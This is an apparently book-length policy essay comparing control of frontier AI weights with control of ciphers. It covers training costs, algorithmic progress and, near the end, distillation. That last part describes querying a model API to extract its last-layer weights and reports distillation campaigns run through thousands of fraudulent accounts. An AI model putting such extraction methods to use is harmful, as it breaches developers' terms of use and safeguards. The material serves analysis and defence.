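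Control over a number therefore depends on who has copies of it and how hard it is for everyone else to find that number, or something equally good, without a copy. Calling the number mathematics doesn't answer either question. Anyone can already get a copy of a published cipher or the weights of Kimi K3. When a developer keeps its weights closed, outsiders who cannot steal them have to build an equivalent, and how long the developer's control lasts depends on how much that costs.

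## What it costs to make a cipher or a frontier model again

People who disagree about how hard it is to obtain a frontier model are often thinking of different costs, four of which matter here.

The reproduction cost is what someone without a copy must spend to build something of equal ability. The copying cost is what someone with access to the file must spend to duplicate it. The running cost is the cost of the hardware and energy needed to use a copy. The modification cost is what someone with a copy must spend to change what it does.

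Once a cipher's designers have published it, all four costs are close to zero. For a frontier model's weights they differ enormously.

| Cost | Published cipher | Weights of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | A programmer's time | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, plus chips and experienced staff |
| Copying | Practically nothing | A disk, or a few hours of transfer |
| Running | Practically nothing, on any phone or laptop | Specialised servers and their electricity |
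| Modification | A little editing, though a careless change can ruin the security | From very little to a few million dollars |

Modifying a model is cheap because fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars. Running a model for many users costs more. They estimate that a government would need tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars for its own infrastructure to run capable models for sensitive work, though a team running one copy needs far less.

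The claim that anyone can copy weights is true only of people who can access the file, and they pay only the cost of copying it. Everyone else would have to pay to reproduce the model.

### What counts as reproducing a model

Retraining almost never yields the same file, so reproducing a model means matching its ability. If a government worries about a model's skill at breaking into computers, a rival's model with the same skill is just as dangerous. The government therefore needs to control the ability, and guarding the file helps only while other ways to get that ability are closed or expensive.

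Checking that two models have equal ability is harder than checking that their files are identical. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), compares xAI's Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion weights, with Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion. The smaller model got comparable results on several tests, including a mathematics contest for high-school students, largely because its developers chose and cleaned their training data carefully. Someone who wants a model only for problems like those can have one for a small fraction of what Grok 4 cost, but that may not be possible for someone who wants everything Grok 4 can do.

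Any estimate of reproduction cost therefore applies only to a particular set of abilities. Most estimates below are for general-purpose models that were at or near the frontier when they came out.

### The final training run

Most published estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. The standard historical study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, 2024), examined 41 models that had ranked among the ten largest by training computation when they appeared. It calculated the cost of each run from the electricity and the share of the hardware's useful life that the run used. By this measure, the cost of frontier runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and computing, published the results with a projection that the largest runs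 would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at what cloud companies charge to rent the same chips, and the costs were about twice as high on average. They thought this method overestimated actual costs, because frontier developers usually own their chips or rent them on private terms. A newcomer with neither might well have to pay the higher price.

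Grok 4's 2025 training run is one of the most expensive with a public estimate. In *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*, Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $490 million, more than nine times its estimate for Meta's Llama 3.

Anyone can check the order of magnitude. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

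cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Epoch AI puts Grok 4's training at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu assume a chip that can do at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and achieves 15% to 35% of that in ordinary training. At 35%, the run takes about 400 million chip-hours, or five and a half months on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $800 million. Denain and Wu's price range of $1.50 to $3.00 gives $600 million to $1.2 billion. These results are all higher than $490 million, as one would expect from rental prices, but none is more than three times as high.

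The costs of more recent runs are harder to estimate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the most expensive run to date. As of July 2026, the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. But the chart can include only runs whose cost someone has been able to estimate. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their most resource-intensive models. Any of these companies may have spent more on a run than the record.

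### Experiments, staff and data

A developer doesn't know in advance which training method will work. Before the final run, it tests ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data, and trains some models that it never releases. In a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explained that a company wants to be sure it has the right method before it commits so much computing to one long run.

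This preparation costs far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The other 90% went to experiments, artificial data, basic research and other work. Spending is easier to measure here than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle between jobs, so the final runs probably made up a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

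Developing a model also requires paying staff. Cottier and colleagues attributed 29–49% of the total development cost of a few models to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and only 2–6% to energy. These shares may no longer hold, because spending on chips has grown much faster than any company can hire. Epoch AI has since broken down the spending of three AI companies, but could not separate staff costs for Anthropic, the largest of them.

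The cost of data is the least documented. Anyone can collect text from the public web, but Stanford HAI reports that many firms have turned to private sources as the supply of openly available text declines. Amazon, for example, agreed in May 2025 to license the New York Times's articles for training. A rival can sign similar contracts or train without licensed text. Model-generated data helps in the later stages of training, but Stanford HAI found no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in the first stage.

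The cost of reproducing a frontier model depends on what a team already knows and has. A team that knew exactly what to do, and had the staff and data, might pay only for the final training run, which costs around half a billion dollars for a model on Grok 4's scale. A team that had to discover everything for itself might spend as much as the $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, or more, although that money paid for several models and for research that has been useful since.

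Company accounts for 2026 contain much larger sums. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, it disclosed when it filed to list its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the third quarter at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These are poor estimates of what a model costs to build, because Anthropic also needs computers to answer its customers' questions. A rival that only wanted the weights could avoid that expense, but it would have no revenue from customers.

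### Getting the chips first

The cost attributed to a training run is much smaller than the price of the machines it uses. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $4 billion and lasts four years. A 100-day run on the whole cluster uses up about 7% of its life, so the method of Cottier and colleagues would put the cost of the run at about $270 million, plus electricity. Someone still has to pay the other $3.7 billion. A developer can spread it over later models and paying customers, or rent from a company that has already bought the chips. A group that wants to train one model in secret can't easily do either.

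The $4 billion figure is realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy's estimates, put the price of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion and its electricity demand at 130 to 180 megawatts. New power and cooling can take years to arrange. The leading companies are now building on an even larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and that about half of that falls due before the end of 2030.

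The chips also come from few suppliers. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that one designer, Nvidia, accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. The volunteers who rewrote PGP abroad faced no such constraint because they used computers they already owned.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

People often contrast these billions with a much lower figure from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of V3, a model that rivalled leading American models on many tests, and reported that training it had cost about $5.6 million. If that were the full price of a near-frontier model, thousands of companies could afford one.

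The $5.6 million is the price of the final run. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Its technical report stated that the sum left out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The sum also left out salaries and the purchase of the chips. A developer needs more than 1,900 chips running day and night to finish that many chip-hours in two months.

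DeepSeek V3's final training run seems to have cost about a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. But it makes no sense to compare the cost of one run with an American company's annual budget, as many commentators did.

Two other Chinese developers that publish many of their weights have since provided something closer to a full account. MiniMax and Z.ai (the company also known as Zhipu, whose later model came close to Anthropic's at finding security flaws) both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on computing. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with estimates for the models that each company had released:

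| Company | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $500 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

If DeepSeek's spending followed any of these proportions, all the computing behind V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million, including $5.6 million for the final run. That is a guess, since the percentages cover everything a company released over about a year and DeepSeek may have worked differently. The two Chinese companies' figures stop in 2025, and an open-weight model as large as Kimi K3, from July 2026, probably cost considerably more to train than anything in the table.

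Even so, the table suggests that cost alone will not keep frontier models rare. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI on research computing. Their models were not as good as OpenAI's best, but good enough to compete for customers.

Denain and Wu suggest that followers can save money because leaders have already done the exploring. A follower can read papers, listen to rumours, study how a leading model behaves or train on its answers. Sometimes it is enough to know that a thing can be done. If so, followers should need fewer experiments, and final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Even for MiniMax, the share spent on final runs drops to about 12% when its video models are excluded, which is not far above OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the matter.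 I think followers very likely save something, but these figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

### How many developers can pay

According to Epoch AI, five developers made up the frontier in computing power at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which now makes the Grok models. Epoch AI also counts six leading AI companies in China, which together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Eleven is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many organisations currently have the money and staff to build a model at or near the frontier.

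The looser standard of building a notable model gives a somewhat higher number. Stanford HAI's list for 2025 has 20 organisations, including Nvidia, the Korean company LG and several universities. But a model can be notable for reasons other than its general ability, and academics now rarely build one on their own. Of the 95 notable models that year, 87 came from industry and one from academia alone.

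More organisations than these could find the money. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so others have plenty of chips. Some governments are also willing to spend enough to cover many training runs. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia's national AI company has plans for more than $100 billion.

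Neither country has a frontier model. The Emirates produced Falcon, a family of open-weight models, but the country depends on American chips and accepted American conditions to get them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index whose top fifty models all come from the United States or China, and they judge that no other state is credibly on the way to building a frontier model independently.

These governments also lack experience, which is difficult to buy quickly. Grok 4's developer, for example, had money, chips and good engineers. Transformer reports that the first stage of the model's training used more data than any other model's, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some observers suspect that it lacked improved methods that those companies had found through experiments.

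Eleven is a tiny number next to the hundreds of foreign encryption products that the controls of the 1990s had to contend with.

### Years of expert work on ciphers

One could object that good ciphers are expensive to develop too, since designing one takes rare skill and most attempts fail. The US government's standards institute spent nearly five years, from 1997 to 2001, on the public competition that led to AES, and cryptographers from many countries spent much of that time trying to break each other's entries. Reproducing AES would be expensive if somebody had to repeat all that work.

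Nobody has to repeat the experts' work of designing a cipher, because the published cipher contains the full result. A team with a perfect description of how to train Grok 4 could skip the failed experiments, but would still need hundreds of millions of chip-hours.

Most AI companies don't fully describe how they train their models anyway. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and fully open-sourced the code for only four.

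The objection does succeed for open weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives away the result of the whole computation, just as cryptographers give away their work when they publish a cipher. Others can then download the model instead of paying to reproduce it. Nobel and colleagues warn that open components can let adversaries skip years of work and billions of dollars in building rival systems. A model's high cost is therefore a barrier only while every developer that has paid it keeps the weights closed.

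### Several owners of an expensive thing

A more serious difficulty is that something very expensive can still have many owners, and in AI the owners are competitors who built their models separately. An internal Google memo leaked in 2023 argued that the leading companies had "no moat", meaning nothing to stop others from catching up. Stanford HAI now reports that the gap between the top models is shrinking, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed.

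A government can give orders only to developers within its reach. The United States could make Anthropic switch off two models within days, but it has no such power over Alibaba or DeepSeek. Even if every American company obeys an American rule, the rule may therefore delay the spread of an ability only until a Chinese company matches it. The encryption controls had the same weakness, since they bound Microsoft but not programmers in Finland.

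Having several owners also makes it more likely that one of them will publish, and a single release is enough for anyone to get a copy. Suppose each of eleven developers has a one-in-ten chance of releasing weights with a certain ability this year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^11, or about 69%. With five developers it is 41%, and with one it is 10%. Real developers don't decide independently, and several of the Chinese ones publish weights as a matter of policy, so the true chance may well be higher.

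Still, it matters that there are only eleven owners, because governments know who they are and where their data centres are. Washington and Beijing together have authority over all of them and could in principle agree on a rule. Such a rule would have been useless against ciphers, which any student could program. The two governments may never agree on one, but the small number of developers makes the possibility worth considering.

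This small number of owners will grow for any fixed level of ability. Grok 3, in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 operations in training. If the trend continues, Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed that mark by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. One company may own several of these models, so the number of owners will grow more slowly than the number of models. The number of owners will grow faster if developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation.

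## How algorithmic progress and cheaper chips lower the cost

Training Grok 4 cost an estimated half a billion dollars in 2025, but matching it later will cost less. Chip makers offer more computing power per dollar every year. Researchers also find methods that reach the same ability with fewer arithmetic operations, a trend known as algorithmic progress. Developers get better at choosing and cleaning training data, so a model learns more from the same amount of text. Most measurements of algorithmic progress include this effect.

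Training a program to recognise objects in pictures with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

### The halving-time formula

If the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by the same proportion every year, a single number describes the fall. This is the halving time, h, after which the cost is half what it was. If the cost today is C0, the cost after a time t is:

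C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose C0 is $500 million, roughly the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. The halving times of 12 and 8 months below are illustrative.

| | h = 12 months | h = 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cost after one year | $250 million | $177 million |
| Cost after three years | $62.5 million | $22 million |
| Cost after five years | $16 million | $2.8 million |
| Time until the cost is $1 million | about nine years | about six years |

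A fall from $500 million to $1 million takes about nine halvings, because 2^9 is 512. A four-month difference in the halving time therefore moves the date by three years.

The formula covers only the computation in the final training run. The cost of salaries and failed experiments may not fall as fast, especially while the leading companies keep their best methods secret.

Chips alone would lower the cost slowly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the cost would take more than fifteen years to fall from $500 million to $1 million. If better methods and data also each year halve the number of operations needed, the two gains multiply. The cost then falls by a factor of about 3 (2 × 1.49) each year, which means it halves every seven to eight months.

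### GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026

The best-documented example is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious use. It published a much smaller version and released larger ones in stages.

Some other developers also withheld their large models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a comparable model called GROVER and kept its large versions private. But withholding could work only if every developer with a comparable model did it. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University and two colleagues trained their own 1.5-billion-weight model and put the weights online. They observed in *OpenGPT-2* that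 OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate.

OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* says that others had released larger language models since August. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a test case of a complete staged release. In practice, outsiders had gone without a model of this size for about six months.

The cost of training one has fallen ever since. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains a free program called nanochat that trains a small chatbot from scratch. One goal of the project is to train a model that beats GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests as quickly as possible.

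| Date | Training run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours on 32 chips | about $43,000 |
| October 2025 | 12 hours on 8 newer chips | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours on 8 chips | about $73 |
| March 2026 | 2.02 hours on 8 chips | about $48 |

The October figure follows from the time and rental price in Willison's *nanochat* (2025). The January figure comes from a note quoted in Willison (2026), in which Karpathy calculates that the cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves about every nine months. The March figure is from Karpathy's own *nanochat* page, which adds that the cost might be only $15 on spare capacity that the cloud company can reclaim at any time. The last improvement in the table came from changing the training data, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

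GPT-2 is good evidence of how training costs fall, but it tells us little about what happens when a seriously dangerous ability becomes cheap. Training it originally cost $43,000, which a university group could have afforded, whereas Grok 4, a frontier model, cost about 11,000 times as much. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless. Karpathy compares talking to a model of this grade to talking to a kindergartener.

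### How fast methods improve

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much of the improvement in AI models comes from extra computation and attribute the rest to better methods and data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from more than 200 results on two text-prediction tests that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any time, which is clearly untrue. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower.

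Models soon outgrow any one test, so a later study combined many. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in ability from extra computation, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models because Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. One Llama family implies a factor of 4 and another a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

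Another approach is to pick a level of ability, plot each model that reached it with less computation than any before, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this for many levels. The computation needed fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average, halving every two months, and the median fall was 16-fold. A commenter on the essay on LessWrong, an internet forum, thought 60-fold was too high but threefold too low.

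Extrapolating from so few points can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the computation. If that happened every month for a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses this example in a review of published estimates. Its best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This estimate is higher than most earlier ones partly because it is meant to include the later stages of training, for which there is little public data.

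*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that are closer together, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. They support each other less than their closeness suggests, because the six-month figure is a guess by Dario Amodei and the 7½-month figure, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running models, not training them.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

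If better methods and data had made training ten times more efficient every year, it would have become about a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs are fairly similar. It suggests that much of the measured progress came from better data, and that some new methods save far more computation in large training runs than in small ones.

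To test the effect of scale, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed the improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time. Most had each reduced the necessary computation by less than half. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, made small models only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested methods brought the total gain to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues.

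They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range they examined. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text together account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

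This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which used at most about 10^18 operations, while the 2023 runs in the calculation used more than 10^22. But if the finding is right, better methods have helped small developers much less than large ones. For a run of 10^16 operations, a decade of better methods may have brought only a 20-fold saving, less than the 32-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years.

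It also means that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger transformers can appear to become 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs, while gaining nothing compared with an ordinary transformer. A developer who already uses transformers cannot repeat the switch from LSTMs.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much data contributed to training efficiency. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made training 1.57 times as efficient each year, so the compute needed halved about every 18 months. Small developers can benefit from the better data because anyone can download these collections.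 However, Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can learn from almost anything. Their tests were also fairly easy.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on eight chips, gives a similar result. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors, who cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes between May 2024 and March 2026. Much of this was catching up, since ideas taken directly from existing papers and software produced a 6.7-fold speed-up, while newly invented ones produced only a 1.6-fold speed-up. Since the original GPT-2 in 2019, the computation needed has fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year.

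The table below compares the central estimates. The last two columns add Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for chips.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Halving time | Halving time with cheaper chips | Time from $500 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57× | 18 months | 10 months | 7.3 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to large runs | 2.1× | 11 months | 7 months | 5.4 years |
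| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 8 months | 6 months | 4.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 5 months | 4 months | 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 4 months | 3 months | 2.3 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2 months | 2 months | 1.4 years |

The top row fits Karpathy's experience with GPT-2, whose training cost halved about every nine months. For a model on Grok 4's scale, the faster estimates may be more accurate at first. But if many methods help most in large runs, progress should slow as the training run needed for such a model gets smaller, and a group with $1 million would probably wait longer to afford it than those estimates imply.

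*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests that this may be because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that worked at scale. If so, researchers who could not get more chips might look for methods that help small runs, and find them.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given level of ability takes less money to reach, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more ability, including for the companies already in the lead.

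They illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. The large developer is the first to train a model with some new ability, followed by the company and then the individual. If the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months, a company with $20 million could match a $500 million model after about three years, and an individual with $10,000 could do so after about ten. The large developer would be well ahead by then, because after only three years its $500 million would train a model that would have cost about $11 billion at the start.

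Leading developers are also spending more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year. If developers train a $500 million model and a year later train one that costs $1.75 billion, a group with $1 million needs about six years to match the first and more than seven to match the second. The group therefore falls further behind, even though the models it can train keep improving.

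A control that protects a lead can therefore last a long time. If a government keeps advanced chips from a rival, better methods help both sides, and the country's own companies can stay ahead as long as they have more computing power and keep investing. The lead shrinks if useful performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing by spending more on them.

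A control that denies others a fixed dangerous ability works only for a limited time, because that ability becomes cheaper to reach. If a model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a model with the same ability will still be enough when it becomes affordable, even if the best models are far more capable by then. Rules that apply above a fixed amount of computation have the same weakness. If better methods alone halve the computation required every eight months, an ability that first needs 10^26 operations needs about 3.5 × 10^25 a year later, and a developer can reach it without crossing a threshold of 10^26.

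How long a control works also depends on whom it is meant to stop. The formula gives the wait for groups that can't afford the full price. A rival government or an established developer like Zhipu may be able to pay it immediately.

### Whether defences can improve in time

A control that eventually stops working may still be useful if people use the delay to protect themselves. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They argue that governments should use this period to prepare, and should require leading developers to share what they know about the risks.

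The case for this is strongest in computer security. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to the software's maintainers as to attackers. If the maintainers have it three years earlier, they can find and repair many flaws before criminals can afford a similar model. By then the maintainers should have a better one, and large developers can run many more copies than a criminal group can.

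Developers may see no profit in building defences, so Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to pay for them. Defensive systems may also need access to sensitive networks or private messages. Even when a repair exists, people may not install it. Browsers, for example, still accepted export-grade encryption keys more than a decade after the rules requiring them had ended. The advantage is smallest against a state or large company whose own models are close to the frontier.

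The delay may be much less useful in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. A cure would also have to pass trials, go into production and reach patients, whereas a software fix can reach millions of machines in a day. They suggest controlling the physical materials instead, for instance by restricting laboratory equipment and checking orders for synthetic DNA. Those controls don't depend on the cost of training a model, so they could remain useful even after it becomes cheap to train one that can design such agents.

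The 2023 argument by Pilz and colleagues is a conceptual model and includes no measurements of how fast defences improve. It supports delay where defenders have a realistic plan for using the time. How much time they get depends on more than the cost of training from scratch, because a rival can also save money by training its model on a stronger model's answers.

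## How distillation copies ability without copying weights

In distillation, a developer that wants to match a frontier model asks it questions and trains its own model on the answers, which lets the developer skip much of the research behind the original. The stronger model is called the teacher and the one being trained is called the student. The teacher's weights never leave the company that owns them, and the student ends up with different weights but some of the same abilities.

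Distillation is an old technique and usually uncontroversial. AI companies distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), which proposes a way to hinder distillation, notes that OpenAI offers it to customers as a service. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

### From prompts to a trained student

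The student's developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, either its own or an open-weight one, and chooses a skill to improve, such as programming. The developer writes prompts that call for the skill in as many different situations as possible, sends them to the teacher, and stores the answers. The most useful answers include the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps that many models write out before a final answer. Where a computer can check the answers, for instance by running a program, the developer throws away the wrong ones.

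Training on the stored answers is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's text word by word. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts new problems by itself, a checking program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The teacher can help here too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), some distillers collect tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria.

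Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many published examples of distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one from November 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had a cheaper OpenAI model translate the answers, which gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can use it repeatedly.

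The fine-tuning needs little computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. For a student with 70 billion weights and 30 billion tokens of answers:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^10) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 operations

That is about one forty-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4, though reinforcement learning can add a good deal more. The student must also already be a capable model. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 500 times as many as in this example. Distillation therefore takes little compute compared with the training that comes before it, which a developer can skip by starting from open weights.

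### Text, probabilities and weights

How quickly a student learns depends partly on what the teacher's service returns. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the service normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and everything else 4%. The text shows only the token picked, probably Canberra, while the full probabilities also show that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than Oslo.

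Let p(w) be the teacher's probability for a token w, and q(w) the student's. Training on text reduces −log q(w) for the token that the teacher happened to pick. Training on full probabilities reduces

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

summed over all tokens. The first quantity equals the second on average, so enough text eventually conveys the same information. It does so slowly. Estimating Sydney's 6% to within about one percentage point takes some 560 picks, while the full list gives it at once. Commercial services usually return only text, or the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the whole list.

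Neither method recovers the teacher's weights, which is a separate and much harder problem. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues solved a small part of it in 2024, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A model's last layer multiplies an internal list of d numbers by a fixed table of weights to get a score for each of tens of thousands of tokens. Every list of scores it can produce is therefore a combination of the same d basic patterns. Carlini and colleagues collected more than d lists from each of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and counted the independent patterns to find that d was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also recovered the table of weights from these lists, except for a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output.

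The attack cost less than $20 in fees, and the researchers estimated that extracting the last layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then restricted the features that the attack relied on. The attack didn't reach the deeper layers, which contain most of a large model's weights, but a rival that only wants the model's ability doesn't need those weights.

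### A cipher's outputs and a model's answers

Cryptographers require a cipher to withstand this kind of querying. In a standard definition of security, an attacker may choose any practical number of messages and see how the cipher scrambles them under one secret key. The cipher is secure if no feasible computation can distinguish its outputs from those of a randomly chosen scrambling. As far as anyone knows, AES meets this standard. It turns each 128-bit block into another 128-bit block. An attacker who has seen a billion input-output pairs can rule out the billion outputs already used, but still has only about one chance in 3.4 × 10^38 of guessing the output for a new block.

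A bank's web server can therefore encrypt messages for millions of strangers without helping any of them read another customer's messages. An AI company can't sell its model's answers without giving customers examples that could train another model. Customers pay for a model because it applies general patterns to new questions, and a student model can learn those patterns from the answers. A cipher would be broken if its outputs were predictable in this way.

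In this respect a model in use is harder to protect than a key. A company can guard its weights perfectly and still give away some of the model's ability by serving customers. It also can't fix the problem the way a user can replace a leaked key, because the student model already has its own weights. But distillation is slower than stealing the weights file, and it yields only an imperfect version of the skills that the distiller's prompts covered, whereas a thief gets everything the model can do.

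### Millions of questions to Claude

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, about a larger campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba. In the letter, Anthropic reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

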